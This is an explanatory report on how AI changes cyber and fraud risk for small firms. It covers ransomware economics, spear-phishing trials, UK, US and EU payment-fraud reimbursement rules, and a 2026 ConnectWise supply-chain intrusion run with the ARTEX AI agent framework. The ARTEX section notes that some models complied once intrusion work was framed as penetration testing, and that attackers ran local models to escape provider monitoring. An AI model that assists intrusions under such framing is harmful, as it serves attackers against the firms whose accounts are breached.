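*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, tries to quantify the effect of AI for victims of different sizes. One of its nine scenarios involves the ransomware gang mentioned earlier, which prefers firms with 75 to 250 staff. In a companion scenario, a similar gang attacks firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion. The gangs hope for a ransom of about $100,000 from the smaller firms and about $1 million from the larger ones.

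The model multiplies the number of gangs by the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. The researchers first estimated these figures for attacks without AI. They began with about 700 ransomware groups and kept only those of the right size that pursue such firms, both lock and steal data, and get in through software flaws. That left about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Each makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

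The central figures give 2,000 attempts a year, but the two low figures combined give 75 and the two high ones give 20,000. The baseline is therefore very uncertain, even before estimating what AI adds.

Nine human cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the quantities as models became able to solve harder test problems. The researchers also had a language model play five imaginary experts. The human and simulated experts broadly agreed about the chances of success, but not about the number of gangs, the number of attempts or the damage. In some cases, the humans expected an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

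The results by firm size support Carlini and colleagues' view. With AI, more gangs attack the smaller firms, and successful attacks on those firms rise steeply. The number of gangs attacking the larger firms hardly changes, and successful attacks on those firms rise only modestly.

This comparison deserves little weight, though, because the researchers consulted human experts only about the smaller firms. The figures for larger firms come from the simulated experts, who expected the AI of 2025 to reduce the total harm to large firms, partly because it would hinder skilled criminals. The researchers suspect that the way the language model expressed uncertainty also contributed to this result. They advise against basing decisions on any of their exact numbers.

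The model assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the best AI and leaves out any improvement in defense, both of which raise its estimates. But its figures for current AI date from October 2025, when the best recorded result on one of its two benchmarks was 12.5%. The model's higher setting, which assumes AI can solve every problem in both benchmarks, is probably the better guide now, and it gives larger increases in harm.

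### Why many small firms might still escape

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why so few internet users came to harm when so many neglected basic precautions. He distinguished attacks that can reach many more victims with little extra effort from attacks that take effort for each victim. A criminal who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people, so must find victims worth much more than the average. Because wealth is concentrated, most people are worth less than the average, and this kind of attacker ignores them however careless they are.

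Herley and Dinei Florêncio added in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that an attack has to be profitable on average across everyone the criminal tries it on. Knowing a dog's name might occasionally get a criminal into its owner's bank account, for example, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than those accounts were worth.

AI has weakened this argument considerably, because a model can look for the dog's name at very little cost. It also affects a related point in Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). An implausible email helps a swindler because skeptical people ignore it, so the swindler wastes no time on people who will never pay. A swindler who uses a language model to write replies can send a plausible email and pursue everyone who answers without spending that time.

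Herley's reasoning still applies wherever an attack requires human work for each victim. In the booking-program example, suppose AI lowers the cost of preparation to $5,000, but the criminal must still spend an average of $35 per firm on work that AI cannot do. The profit per firm falls from $40 to $5, so the 500 firms bring in $2,500, half the cost of preparation, and the criminal loses money again. Whether small firms stay safe therefore depends less on the cost of finding flaws than on how much human work each victim still requires of the criminal.

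Some of that work comes after the break-in. In the Unit 42 case, the agents took over the network in less than ten hours, but the attacker then had to negotiate with the victim. A gang must also turn the ransom into money it can spend. Sources used in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* put the fee for disguising the origin of cryptocurrency at 1% to 3%, and the ransomware supplier's share at about 20%. Those costs shrink with the ransom, so they do not rule out small victims. But a gang also has running costs, such as paying its members, that it must cover whether the ransoms are large or small.

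The researchers cite a rough 2021 estimate that a ransomware group's costs are $100,000 a month or more. After both deductions, a gang keeps about 78% of each ransom, so covering $1.2 million a year would take two payments of $1 million, 16 of $100,000, or just over 300 of $5,000. To collect that many $5,000 payments, the gang would have to complete about six successful negotiations a week, on top of many more that failed. If AI cut the gang's costs by 90%, about 31 payments of $5,000 a year would be enough, which a small group could manage.

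The human experts pointed to obstacles that AI does not remove. For a newcomer to ransomware, the hardest step may be getting accepted by an established operation. LockBit, once the largest, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims are also more likely to pay a group whose name they recognize. A gang that could attack ten times as many firms might hold back because the extra attacks would draw police attention.

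These obstacles matter less in payment redirection fraud, where the criminal doesn't need to negotiate or have a reputation but still has to launder the money. If AI makes small firms worth attacking, the effect should therefore appear in this kind of fraud before it appears in ransomware.

Another reason for doubt is that a criminal who saves a week's work through AI may use the time to attack a second large company rather than fifty small ones. Koch expects large companies to keep facing more attacks in absolute terms.

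Large targets also have drawbacks for criminals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the most valuable targets in finance are also the best defended, and that attacking them invites a police investigation and retaliation. It concludes that criminals seeking profit will spread their attacks over weakly defended targets at the edges of the financial system, while states seeking disruption, which care much less about cost, may attack the center.

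### If defense becomes cheaper too

The test on browser extensions cost $1.35 per program, and a developer could have run it for that price before release. Carlini and colleagues hope that models will warn users of new kinds of attack before those attacks spread, but they caution that a criminal who knows a model is checking for attacks may find ways to evade it. Business of Tech reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites, and OpenAI have announced a service that finds flaws, ranks them and drafts repairs for a person to approve.

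Unit 42, by contrast, judges that AI has moved the advantage from defenders to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Defenders also had some success in Unit 42's own case, where an ordinary rule against unapproved changes to important files stopped part of the attack.

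Cheaper defense will not help everyone equally. A large company can buy an AI tool that finds flaws and employ people to act on its findings. A firm with eight staff and no security employee benefits only if its software vendor or managed service provider does that work, so default settings and the vendor's own testing matter more than the price of the tool.

### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations about who will be attacked as AI improves.

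| Argument | Attacks on small firms | Attacks on large firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes tailored attacks cheap (Carlini and colleagues) | Rise steeply from a low level | Rise less |
| Work remains for each victim (Herley) | Generic attacks continue, tailored ones stay rare | Tailored attacks rise |
| Large victims pay more | Rise little | Rise most |
| Defense gets cheaper, but only for firms with security staff | Stay level or rise | Fall |
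| Defense gets cheaper and comes built into products | Fall | Fall |

Carlini and colleagues could be right about the direction of change even if small firms are still attacked less often than large ones. For example, if the attack rate for small firms rose from 1% to 3% a year while the rate for large firms stayed at 7%, large firms would still be at more than twice the risk.

Attack rates for small and large firms have to be tracked separately over time, because the gap between them could also narrow if large firms bought better defenses. In the British survey, large firms report more attacks and the rate among small firms is not rising, which so far gives more support to the skeptics. But the survey's interviews ended in December 2025, nine months before Unit 42 described an intrusion run by AI agents. A rise in attacks through software with few users would be more specific evidence, because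 it follows only from the argument that attacks now take less work to prepare.

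## Payment fraud, and the British rule that makes banks repay the smallest firms

Payment redirection fraud often begins when a criminal gets into the email account of a firm or one of its suppliers. The criminal reads the messages until a real invoice is due, then writes as the supplier to say that its bank details have changed. In another version, the criminal poses as the owner and tells the bookkeeper to make an urgent payment. Sometimes a criminal can do either with only a forged sender address, without getting into an account. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), British banks report the first version as invoice and mandate fraud and the second as CEO fraud.

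A large company can have one employee enter a new payee and another approve the payment. If the owner or a single bookkeeper does both, a criminal has to convince only one person. The simplest protection is to ring the supplier on a number the firm had before the message arrived. The call takes a few minutes, but somebody has to remember to make it every time a supplier's details change.

Criminals can use an AI model to correct the language of the message and research the firm's staff and suppliers. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, they also use chat tools to imitate the tone and vocabulary of a particular firm's managers. They can then use a cloned voice to "confirm" the new account by telephone. This works on a bookkeeper who waits for the supplier to call, but not on one who calls the supplier on the number already on file. Criminals can repeat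 all of this for the next firm at little cost.

The criminal still needs a bank account to receive the money. The account often belongs to a mule, a person who passes on stolen funds, sometimes without knowing where they came from. Banks can therefore stop a fraud that the victim has not noticed, and much of the legal argument is about whether they should have to.

### What the phishing trials measured

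Heiding and colleagues tested AI's writing and research together in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They sent phishing emails to 101 people in four groups and counted how many clicked a link.

| Emails | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Produced by AI without help | 54% |
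| Produced by AI with a person involved | 56% |

The AI tool gathered information about each target, built a profile and wrote the message. Human experts did equally well, so the gain over the control group probably came from tailoring the message to its reader. Criminals could always do that if they had the time, but the AI tool did it without an expert.

The trial used 2024 models and small groups. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the true click rate behind a result of 54% could be between about 35% and 73%. The trial is good evidence that tailored emails beat generic ones, but much weaker evidence that AI matches experts exactly.

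A later study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), asked participants to rate how suspicious messages seemed instead of counting clicks, because testing such emails on the people they target raises serious ethical concerns. One group saw three AI-written emails and the other saw three real phishing emails from an industry database. Both groups also saw two harmless emails. Neither study tested whether a bookkeeper would change a supplier's account number and send £20,000 to it, which requires much more than clicking a link.

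Heiding and colleagues also had models judge the intention behind emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored well above 90% with few false alarms, and it caught some malicious emails that people had judged harmless. An email provider could run such a check for every customer, including those with no security staff. The check would have less evidence to use when a message comes from a supplier's real mailbox and differs from last month's invoice only in the account number.

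### How much firms lose

Victims reported losing $3 billion to business email compromise in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Only investment fraud had higher reported losses, at $8.6 billion. IC3 now also labels complaints that involve AI. In 2025 it labeled 22,364 complaints, with total losses of $893 million.

Analysts apply the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Business email compromise accounts for $30.3 million of the labeled losses, or 1% of all losses from that crime. The FBI believes many victims don't realize that AI may have played a part. The way victims are asked may also affect how many mention AI, since 41% of the breached small firms in the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey named it as a cause.

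DSIT estimates that 3% of British businesses, about 43,000, suffered a fraud resulting from a cyber breach or attack in the survey year. Many suffered more than one, for a total of about 130,000 frauds. The median victim lost £110 over the year, but the tenth with the largest losses, which would be about 4,300 firms, each lost £12,000 or more. These estimates are based on only 73 victims in the sample, so the £12,000 figure comes from about seven firms. The frauds include types other than payment redirection. Victims blamed hacking or attempted hacking of their online bank accounts in 40% of cases, and phishing in 45%.

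The banks' own figures cover fewer and larger losses. They include only confirmed cases in which the customer authorized the payment, and the figures for business accounts have fallen.

| Business accounts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud: cases | 1,625 | 1,307 | 1,217 |
| Invoice fraud: losses | £35.0m | £32.3m | £28.0m |
| Invoice fraud: share returned | 32% | 39% | 38% |
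| CEO fraud: cases | 382 | 241 | 171 |
| CEO fraud: losses | £11.2m | £11.1m | £4.8m |
| CEO fraud: share returned | 27% | 18% | 23% |

The average invoice fraud in 2025 took about £23,000 and the average CEO fraud about £28,000. Fluent writing and cloned voices should help criminals more with these two frauds than with most others, yet both have become less common since 2023. Criminals may be making more attempts while banks and firms stop more of them, and some victims never tell their bank. But if AI had made these frauds much more profitable in Britain by the end of 2025, losses should have risen.

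None of these sources shows how fraud losses vary with the size of the firm. UK Finance separates business accounts from personal ones but does not divide the businesses by size. DSIT reports attacks by firm size, but its 73 victims are too few to break down that way. IC3 ranks types of crime. These sources therefore do not directly support the claim that small firms lose the most to payment fraud, in total or relative to revenue.

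### The British rule on repayment

Authorized push payment (APP) fraud is British banks' term for fraud in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. Before October 7, 2024, some banks repaid victims under a voluntary code and others mostly didn't. Since then, banks have had to repay victims that are individuals, micro-enterprises or charities with an annual income below £1 million. British payment law defines a micro-enterprise as a business with fewer than 10 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

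Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the victim reports the fraud to the bank that sent the payment. That bank alone decides the claim, normally within five business days, or within 35 if it has to wait for information. It must repay up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct an excess of up to £100. It then recovers half of the repayment from the bank that received the money.

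Making the receiving bank pay part of the reimbursement was the larger change. The regulator reasoned that receiving banks provide the accounts that fraudsters control and use, and needed a financial incentive to find them. Neither bank is the only one that can prevent fraud at the lowest cost, because the sending bank can notice an unusual payment and the receiving bank can notice a suspicious account. Splitting the reimbursement gives both a reason to look.

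A bank can refuse to repay a customer who made a false claim or was grossly negligent. Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness in one of four duties: heeding a specific warning about the payment, reporting the fraud promptly, answering the bank's reasonable questions, and agreeing to a police report. The bank must prove gross negligence, and it cannot refuse on that ground or deduct the excess if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the fraud. Customers must claim within 13 months of the last payment.

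The rule's limits matter more to a business than to most individuals. It covers only Faster Payments, which handles most transfers that people make online, and CHAPS, which handles large same-day ones. It leaves out payments abroad and BACS, a slower system through which victims of APP fraud sent £19.1 million in 2025. A micro-enterprise that pays a false invoice by BACS has no right to repayment under the rule, even if an identical payment by Faster Payments would have qualified.

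### What has happened since

In the rule's first 18 months, victims received £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The figure combines individuals, micro-enterprises and charities. Banks accepted about 301,500 claims with an average loss of roughly £1,200, so most were far smaller than a typical invoice fraud. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of how much a small firm with a large loss would recover.

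Business account holders hit by invoice fraud got back 38% of their losses in 2025, about the same as in 2024, when the rule applied for less than three months. Personal account holders got back 64% of their losses from all kinds of APP fraud. The business figure includes firms of every size, and the most likely explanation is that much of the money belonged to firms too large to qualify or went through payment systems the rule doesn't cover.

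How much a victim recovers also depends on the bank. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the share of confirmed losses repaid ranged from 21% to 94% across payment providers. Some of that variation comes from differences in how they record claims. But one provider rejected more than a quarter of cases because the customer had been careless, while others never rejected a case for that reason.

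The rule was also meant to reduce fraud. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of APP fraud over Faster Payments was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The rule applied to every provider at once, so there was no control group. The best evidence that the rule contributed comes from comparing providers. The five that had received the most stolen money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23%. Providers with the worst records had the most to lose from the rule, but they also had the most room to improve for other reasons, so this pattern is only suggestive.

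UK Finance, however, reports that APP fraud losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Much of the conflict arises because the banks count a case in the year they closed it, while Frontier's evaluators count it in the month the fraud took place. Victims of investment fraud can take a year or more to realize what has happened, so many cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. Without investment fraud, the banks' total still did not fall, at £352 million for 2023 and £355 million for 2025, but it includes payments abroad, which grew and which the rule does not cover.

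Some criminals may have switched to payments abroad. Losses from personal accounts to foreign ones rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Providers spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused most of the £39 million rise in foreign losses, that benefit disappears. The benefit could also be larger, because Frontier Economics expects that fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, and its calculation leaves out victims' distress.

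### Does repayment make payers careless?

A person who expects a refund has less reason to check an invoice. The regulator allowed the £100 excess to discourage such carelessness, but £100 is a small amount to lose on a payment of £60,000.

Banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. These low rates are weak evidence that customers remained careful, because a bank has to prove gross negligence to reject a claim on this ground. Several banks told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless.

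Low awareness of the rule is better evidence. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers were aware of it, and the rest can't have been relying on it. Only about half of victims ask for their money back. False claims also appear rare, at 0.5% of claims by value, although some providers suspect more than they can prove.

The data so far suggest that customers have not become much more careless. They are weaker evidence about the future, because awareness of the rule will probably grow, and better bank controls could be hiding some loss of caution. They also provide no specific evidence about micro-enterprises. A bookkeeper who makes hundreds of payments a year has more opportunity to learn the rule than someone who is defrauded once, but also more reason to keep checking, since the refund may depend on the payment system and the firm's bank.

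### American law and the Studco case

American businesses have no comparable right. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the main federal law on consumers' electronic payments, covers only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes. Transfers between businesses come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted.

*Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* shows how Article 4A works. In 2018, Studco, the New York affiliate of an Australian steel fabricator, received an email that appeared to come from its long-time supplier Olympic Steel, with a request to send future payments to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. Studco made four payments totaling more than $550,000 without telephoning Olympic to check. The account belonged to another victim, a woman who thought she was working for a real estate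 company and who sent the money abroad.

The appeal court described the email as "poorly written," with several signs that it was false. The scheme needed no AI, and it shows that this kind of fraud can succeed without fluent language. A phone call would have exposed it.

Studco sued the credit union because the name on the payments did not match the name on the account. The trial court ruled for Studco, reasoning that the credit union would have discovered the mismatch if it had used due diligence. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Holds UCC Article 4A Requires Beneficiary Bank's Actual Knowledge* (2025). Under Article 4A, a receiving bank "need not determine whether the name and number refer to the same person" and may rely on the account number alone unless it actually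 knows that the two belong to different people.

The credit union's software did produce a warning about the mismatch. In *Brief in Opposition*, a response to Studco's request for a Supreme Court hearing, the credit union's lawyers, Bredehoft and Pratt (2025), say that the warning appeared only after the system had accepted the money, and that it stayed inside the system. They add that even a small institution sees hundreds or thousands of mismatches a day, most of them trivial, such as a surname placed before a first name, and that payments would become extremely slow if staff had to review each one.

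That argument is sound for manual review but weak for automatic checks, which can ignore a reversed name and still detect when one name is a steel company's and the other a private individual's. Article 4A gives the receiving bank little reason to build such a check. It may even discourage the bank from comparing the names, because a bank that never compares them can't know that they differ.

One argument for the American rule is that the institution facing the loss may be small, unlike a large bank. 1st Advantage is a community credit union owned by its depositors. If it had lost, a fairly small organization and its members would have paid for Studco's mistake. The British rule avoids this problem by exempting accounts at credit unions, but the exemption leaves a gap in victims' protection.

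### Payee-name checks in the European Union

The European Union has concentrated on detecting mismatches between the payee's name and the account number. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check for these, at no extra charge, before the customer approves a transfer in euros. Banks in the other member states have until July 2027 to comply. Business customers can opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches. This saves time on payday but leaves unchecked some of the payments that criminals most want to redirect.

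If the names don't match, the bank warns the customer. A customer who pays anyway after a correct warning generally bears the loss. If the bank fails to check properly and the money goes to the wrong person as a result, the bank must refund it. Britain has a similar service, Confirmation of Payee, alongside its repayment rule.

Such a check would probably have stopped the Studco payments, because the bookkeeper would have seen an individual's name instead of Olympic Steel. It works less well if the criminal has opened an account in a similar company name, or has already told the bookkeeper to expect a different name because the supplier now uses a collection agency. AI makes that story easier to write, but the bookkeeper still sees the warning.

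In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a broader Payment Services Regulation, which does not yet apply. It would require refunds for consumers deceived by criminals posing as their own bank, and would make payment providers liable for losses if they fail to operate proper fraud controls. A small firm deceived by a false supplier would benefit only from the second provision, if at all.

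### One £60,000 loss under three sets of rules

Suppose a criminal tricks the bookkeepers at two firms, one with 8 staff and one with 30, into each sending £60,000, or its equivalent, to a fake supplier. Both firms pay into a domestic account, using Faster Payments if they are in Britain. The money is gone by the time they notice, and their banks make no goodwill payment.

| Rules | Loss to the firm of 8 | Loss to the firm of 30 |
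|---|---|---|
| UK | £100 | £60,000 |
| US, receiving bank did not know of the mismatch | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| EU, firm ignored a correct warning | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| EU, bank's failure to check caused the loss | £0 | £0 |

In Britain, the sending bank repays the smaller firm £59,900 and recovers £29,950 of it from the receiving bank. The firm would probably be repaid even if it had ignored a warning that the payee's name did not match the account. To refuse, the bank would have to prove that the firm was grossly negligent, and a warning counts against the customer only if it includes a clear assessment of how likely the payment is to be a scam. A notice of a name mismatch alone might not meet that standard.

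A £60,000 loss is about 10% of a year's revenue for a micro business with average turnover, and 1.7% for an average firm with 10 to 49 staff. The British rule therefore protects the firms that such a loss would hurt most. But a firm can lose all its protection when it hires its tenth employee. About 220,000 British firms have 10 to 49 staff, and many of them, like smaller firms, have one bookkeeper and no second person to approve payments.

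Extending the rule to them would have cost the banks no more than £41 million in 2025, if the number of frauds had stayed the same. That is the difference between the £75.6 million that business accounts of every size lost to APP fraud and the £34.6 million they recovered. The objection that repayment encourages carelessness is stronger for a firm of 30 people, because a second employee can approve any change to a supplier's details in a few minutes. A higher excess would preserve some of the incentive for such firms to make that check, while sparing them a £60,000 loss. None of the three systems charges the company whose AI wrote the message, and that company's liability is a matter for other law.

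## The ConnectWise attack: reaching small firms through their IT suppliers

In October 2026, hackers got into the Microsoft 365 accounts of at least 162 organizations by signing in with a credential belonging to ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managed service providers. Many of the organizations may never have heard of ConnectWise. A bookkeeper can stop a payment fraud by telephoning the supplier, but these organizations had no such precaution available.

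### How one credential opens many organizations

Each organization that uses Microsoft 365 has its own tenant, a separate area that holds its email, files and list of users. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup, formerly called SkyKick, copies a tenant's contents so the organization can restore them after an accident or a ransomware attack. An administrator, often at the managed service provider, approves the application's access once, and after that the application signs in by itself.

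The backup application needs broad access: it must be able to read mailboxes, documents and the staff directory to copy them, and to change them to restore them. ConnectWise holds the application's credential in its own tenant, and anyone who steals it can enter every client tenant that approved the application (IntelFusions, *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants*, 2026). Multi-factor authentication does not prevent this. Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps points out that the application signs in as itself, so there is no user to ask for a second proof of identity (quoted in Palmer, *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*, 2026).

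A small client can hardly judge this risk in advance, because it hired the managed service provider and the provider chose ConnectWise. The provider may not remember where it installed the software. Robert Cioffi, co-founder of a New York provider called Progressive Computing, knew only that his firm had "touched" SkyKick on a couple of projects, according to Burke's *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (2026). A client that asked about ConnectWise could not have inspected the company's internal accounts. After the attack, ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, said that some of its test accounts lacked two-factor authentication (Kovar, *ConnectWise CTO*, 2026). No client would have known about that kind of weakness, though his statement isn't evidence that the hackers used one of those accounts.

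Clients can't tell which suppliers are careful about security, so they have little reason to pay more for one that is. A supplier that spends heavily on security will therefore struggle to recover the cost.

An attack is also hard to detect while it is happening. The intruder's sign-ins appear in an administrator's log under the name of an application that is supposed to sign in. Some things an intruder can do next, such as reading the staff directory, leave no record. ConnectWise can't see inside the tenants of its customers' clients, so it knew which credential the hackers had stolen but not what they did with it in each tenant.

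### From the password attacks to the shutdown

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which is aligned with the Chinese state. The group has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. By September 2026 it was using ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents that break into networks, against hundreds of organizations worldwide.

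In the four days to October 14, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that all of the more than 151,000 attempts failed.

The next day the group used the ConnectWise credential instead. Between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, the backup application requested access to one client tenant after another, a few seconds apart, from an internet address that ConnectWise did not normally use. The security company Huntress, which monitors many of these tenants, concluded that a script was working through a list of targets.

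Huntress had also seen more serious activity in one tenant about two and a half hours earlier. In about five minutes, a different ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator role, then added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other applications. One was a tool that a managed service provider uses to run its clients' systems, so the new credential might give access to that provider's other clients. The other was Huntress's own security software. Huntress has not established that the same people were responsible for both sets of events.

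A second wave on October 15 targeted 16 tenants belonging to organizations in national security, trade, critical minerals and similar fields. It failed because most of those organizations did not use ConnectWise products and so had no such application to abuse, as Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) reports.

ConnectWise began investigating suspicious activity on October 15. On October 17, a Saturday, it shut down Cloud Backup and two related services and revoked the application's access to client tenants. That closed the hackers' original way in but did not remove any accounts or credentials they had already created.

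Cloud Backup was fully back on October 28, after more than 2,300 managed service providers had lost the service for up to 11 days. ConnectWise found no sign that anyone had tampered with the stored backups, but for much of that time clients could not add to them or restore from them. Even a client that the hackers never tried to break into could have been unable to recover from an unrelated ransomware attack.

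### How many clients the hackers got into

The most widely quoted figure, more than 2,250 tenants, is too high if read as a count of victims. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" that many. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated November 13, said the attack "enabled access" to that many. A later version of the FBI's text, which appears in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) of November 19, says instead that the attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins." The later wording is safer because Microsoft has not said how many customers the group compromised.

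| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 2,250 tenants | Attempted sign-ins, according to Microsoft and the FBI's later text |
| 162 tenants | Unauthorized sign-ins that Huntress had confirmed by the evening of October 16 |
| "Multiple" tenants | Further activity after sign-in, according to Microsoft |
| Unknown | Tenants from which the hackers took data |

The 162 is a minimum, because Huntress sees only the tenants it monitors and was still counting. Microsoft also observed "broad successful" sign-ins on October 15. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gives a higher figure in its headline, but "reached" could mean an attempt or a successful sign-in. A successful sign-in doesn't prove theft, and Huntress found no sign that anyone had opened email or files in the one tenant whose log it had examined in detail by then.

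In its best-known statement about the group's success, Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations" (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). In context, this describes the whole campaign since September, not just the ConnectWise attack, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the 2,250 tenants the hackers entered.

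The reported speed of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute probably belongs to the failed password attack on eight organizations, which peaked at that rate. Microsoft gave the figure alongside the 2,250 tenants, but at that speed, one attempt on each tenant would have taken less than a minute. Huntress saw the sign-ins continue for 141 minutes. Attempts on 2,250 tenants spread evenly over that time would average about 16 a minute, which fits Huntress's description much better.

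### What is known about the clients' size

No source gives the size of the organizations whose tenants the hackers tried or entered. Having a tenant doesn't indicate size, since a firm may have one whether it employs five people or 5,000. Cioffi told Burke that the ultimate victims were "Main Street" small businesses, which is plausible because such businesses are typical clients of managed service providers. But this was his opinion, and his own clients were not among the victims.

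The hackers may not have chosen their targets for being small. Huntress alone could review sign-ins for more than 10,000 tenants with ConnectWise applications, over four times as many as the hackers tried. The hackers may have left the rest alone because those tenants used other ConnectWise products. They may also have chosen targets for their data, since a victim's revenue matters little to a group that steals data for a state. In that case, they would have reason to enter a four-person law firm with a defense contractor among its clients, but not a bakery.

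### What AI added

ARTEX carries out penetration testing, in which an organization pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents searches for a way in, tries it and decides what to do next. A developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX as open-source software in July 2026, for authorized tests only. The FBI says various hackers were using it in attacks by August. The developer withdrew it on October 8, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain in circulation.

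The FBI found that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet, and the true number of installations is probably much higher. Some of the exposed consoles may belong to legitimate testers rather than criminals.

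The framework has no AI model of its own. It can use American models such as Claude and GPT, but Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the hackers' installations that analysts examined. They are cheap, and they showed no reluctance when the user described the work as penetration testing. A hacker who runs a downloaded model also avoids monitoring by the provider.

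According to the FBI, ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services, and a hacker can use it to move from a weak supplier into a large company's network. This gives hackers a reason to attack a small supplier even if it has little worth stealing.

AI probably affected the speed of the attack more than the number of clients exposed. Microsoft says AI agents acting for the group signed in to client tenants, explored some of them and changed permissions. *AI, Scripts, Operator* says Huntress' records are consistent with this, and describes scripted tools that a human operator steered. But once the group had the credential, an ordinary script could have tried 2,250 tenants in a morning. Agents are more useful afterward, for working out which accounts and applications are worth taking over, because each tenant is different.

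### Similar attacks before and since

Criminals were reaching small firms through their suppliers before AI agents existed. On July 2, 2021, the ransomware gang REvil attacked users of a Kaseya tool that managed service providers use to control their clients' computers remotely. The gang compromised about 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and, through them, around 1,500 other businesses, or about 25 for each direct customer. The attack hit all 80 clients of one provider, Progressive Computing.

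Attackers also exploited a flaw in a similar tool, N-able's N-central, in August 2026. N-able had detected an attack using the flaw on July 31. On August 2, the day the flaw became public, a ransomware group that Microsoft links to China began deploying a new program, and Microsoft believes the group probably got in through the flaw. Hackers found a way around the first patch, so N-able issued an emergency fix on August 2 and another on August 6. Huntress found that more than half of the N-central cloud servers it could reach among its partners were still unpatched after fixes were available, according to The Record's *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*. The article mentions no use of AI.

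*Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) describes a later case, in November, in which attackers used an add-on for ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote-access tool, to install malicious software.

| Attack | Way in | Suppliers affected | Downstream effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya, 2021 | Remote-management tool | About 60 direct customers | About 1,500 businesses |
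| N-central, August 2026 | Software flaw | A "limited number," according to N-able | Not disclosed |
| Cloud Backup, October 2026 | Stolen credential | Over 2,300 lost the service | Over 2,250 tenants tried, at least 162 entered |
| ScreenConnect add-on, November 2026 | Third-party extension | About 400 had extensions disabled | 288 computers infected |

The table's columns count different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by harm. The Kaseya attack still has the largest confirmed number of downstream businesses, and REvil carried it out without anything like ARTEX.

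### Whether small firms would be safer on their own

Most small firms would probably be worse off without an IT supplier. Cioffi's team learned of the ConnectWise problem on October 16, the day before the shutdown, and within hours found that no client was affected. Huntress had already told the firm that one client had a SkyKick product, which was disabled. An office manager managing her own firm's Microsoft account would have had to come across the news, understand it and find the right log.

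Switching off suppliers' tools is also risky. Huntress advised some providers to consider taking N-central offline, but warned that they would then be unable to see, patch or connect to their clients' computers when they might most need to.

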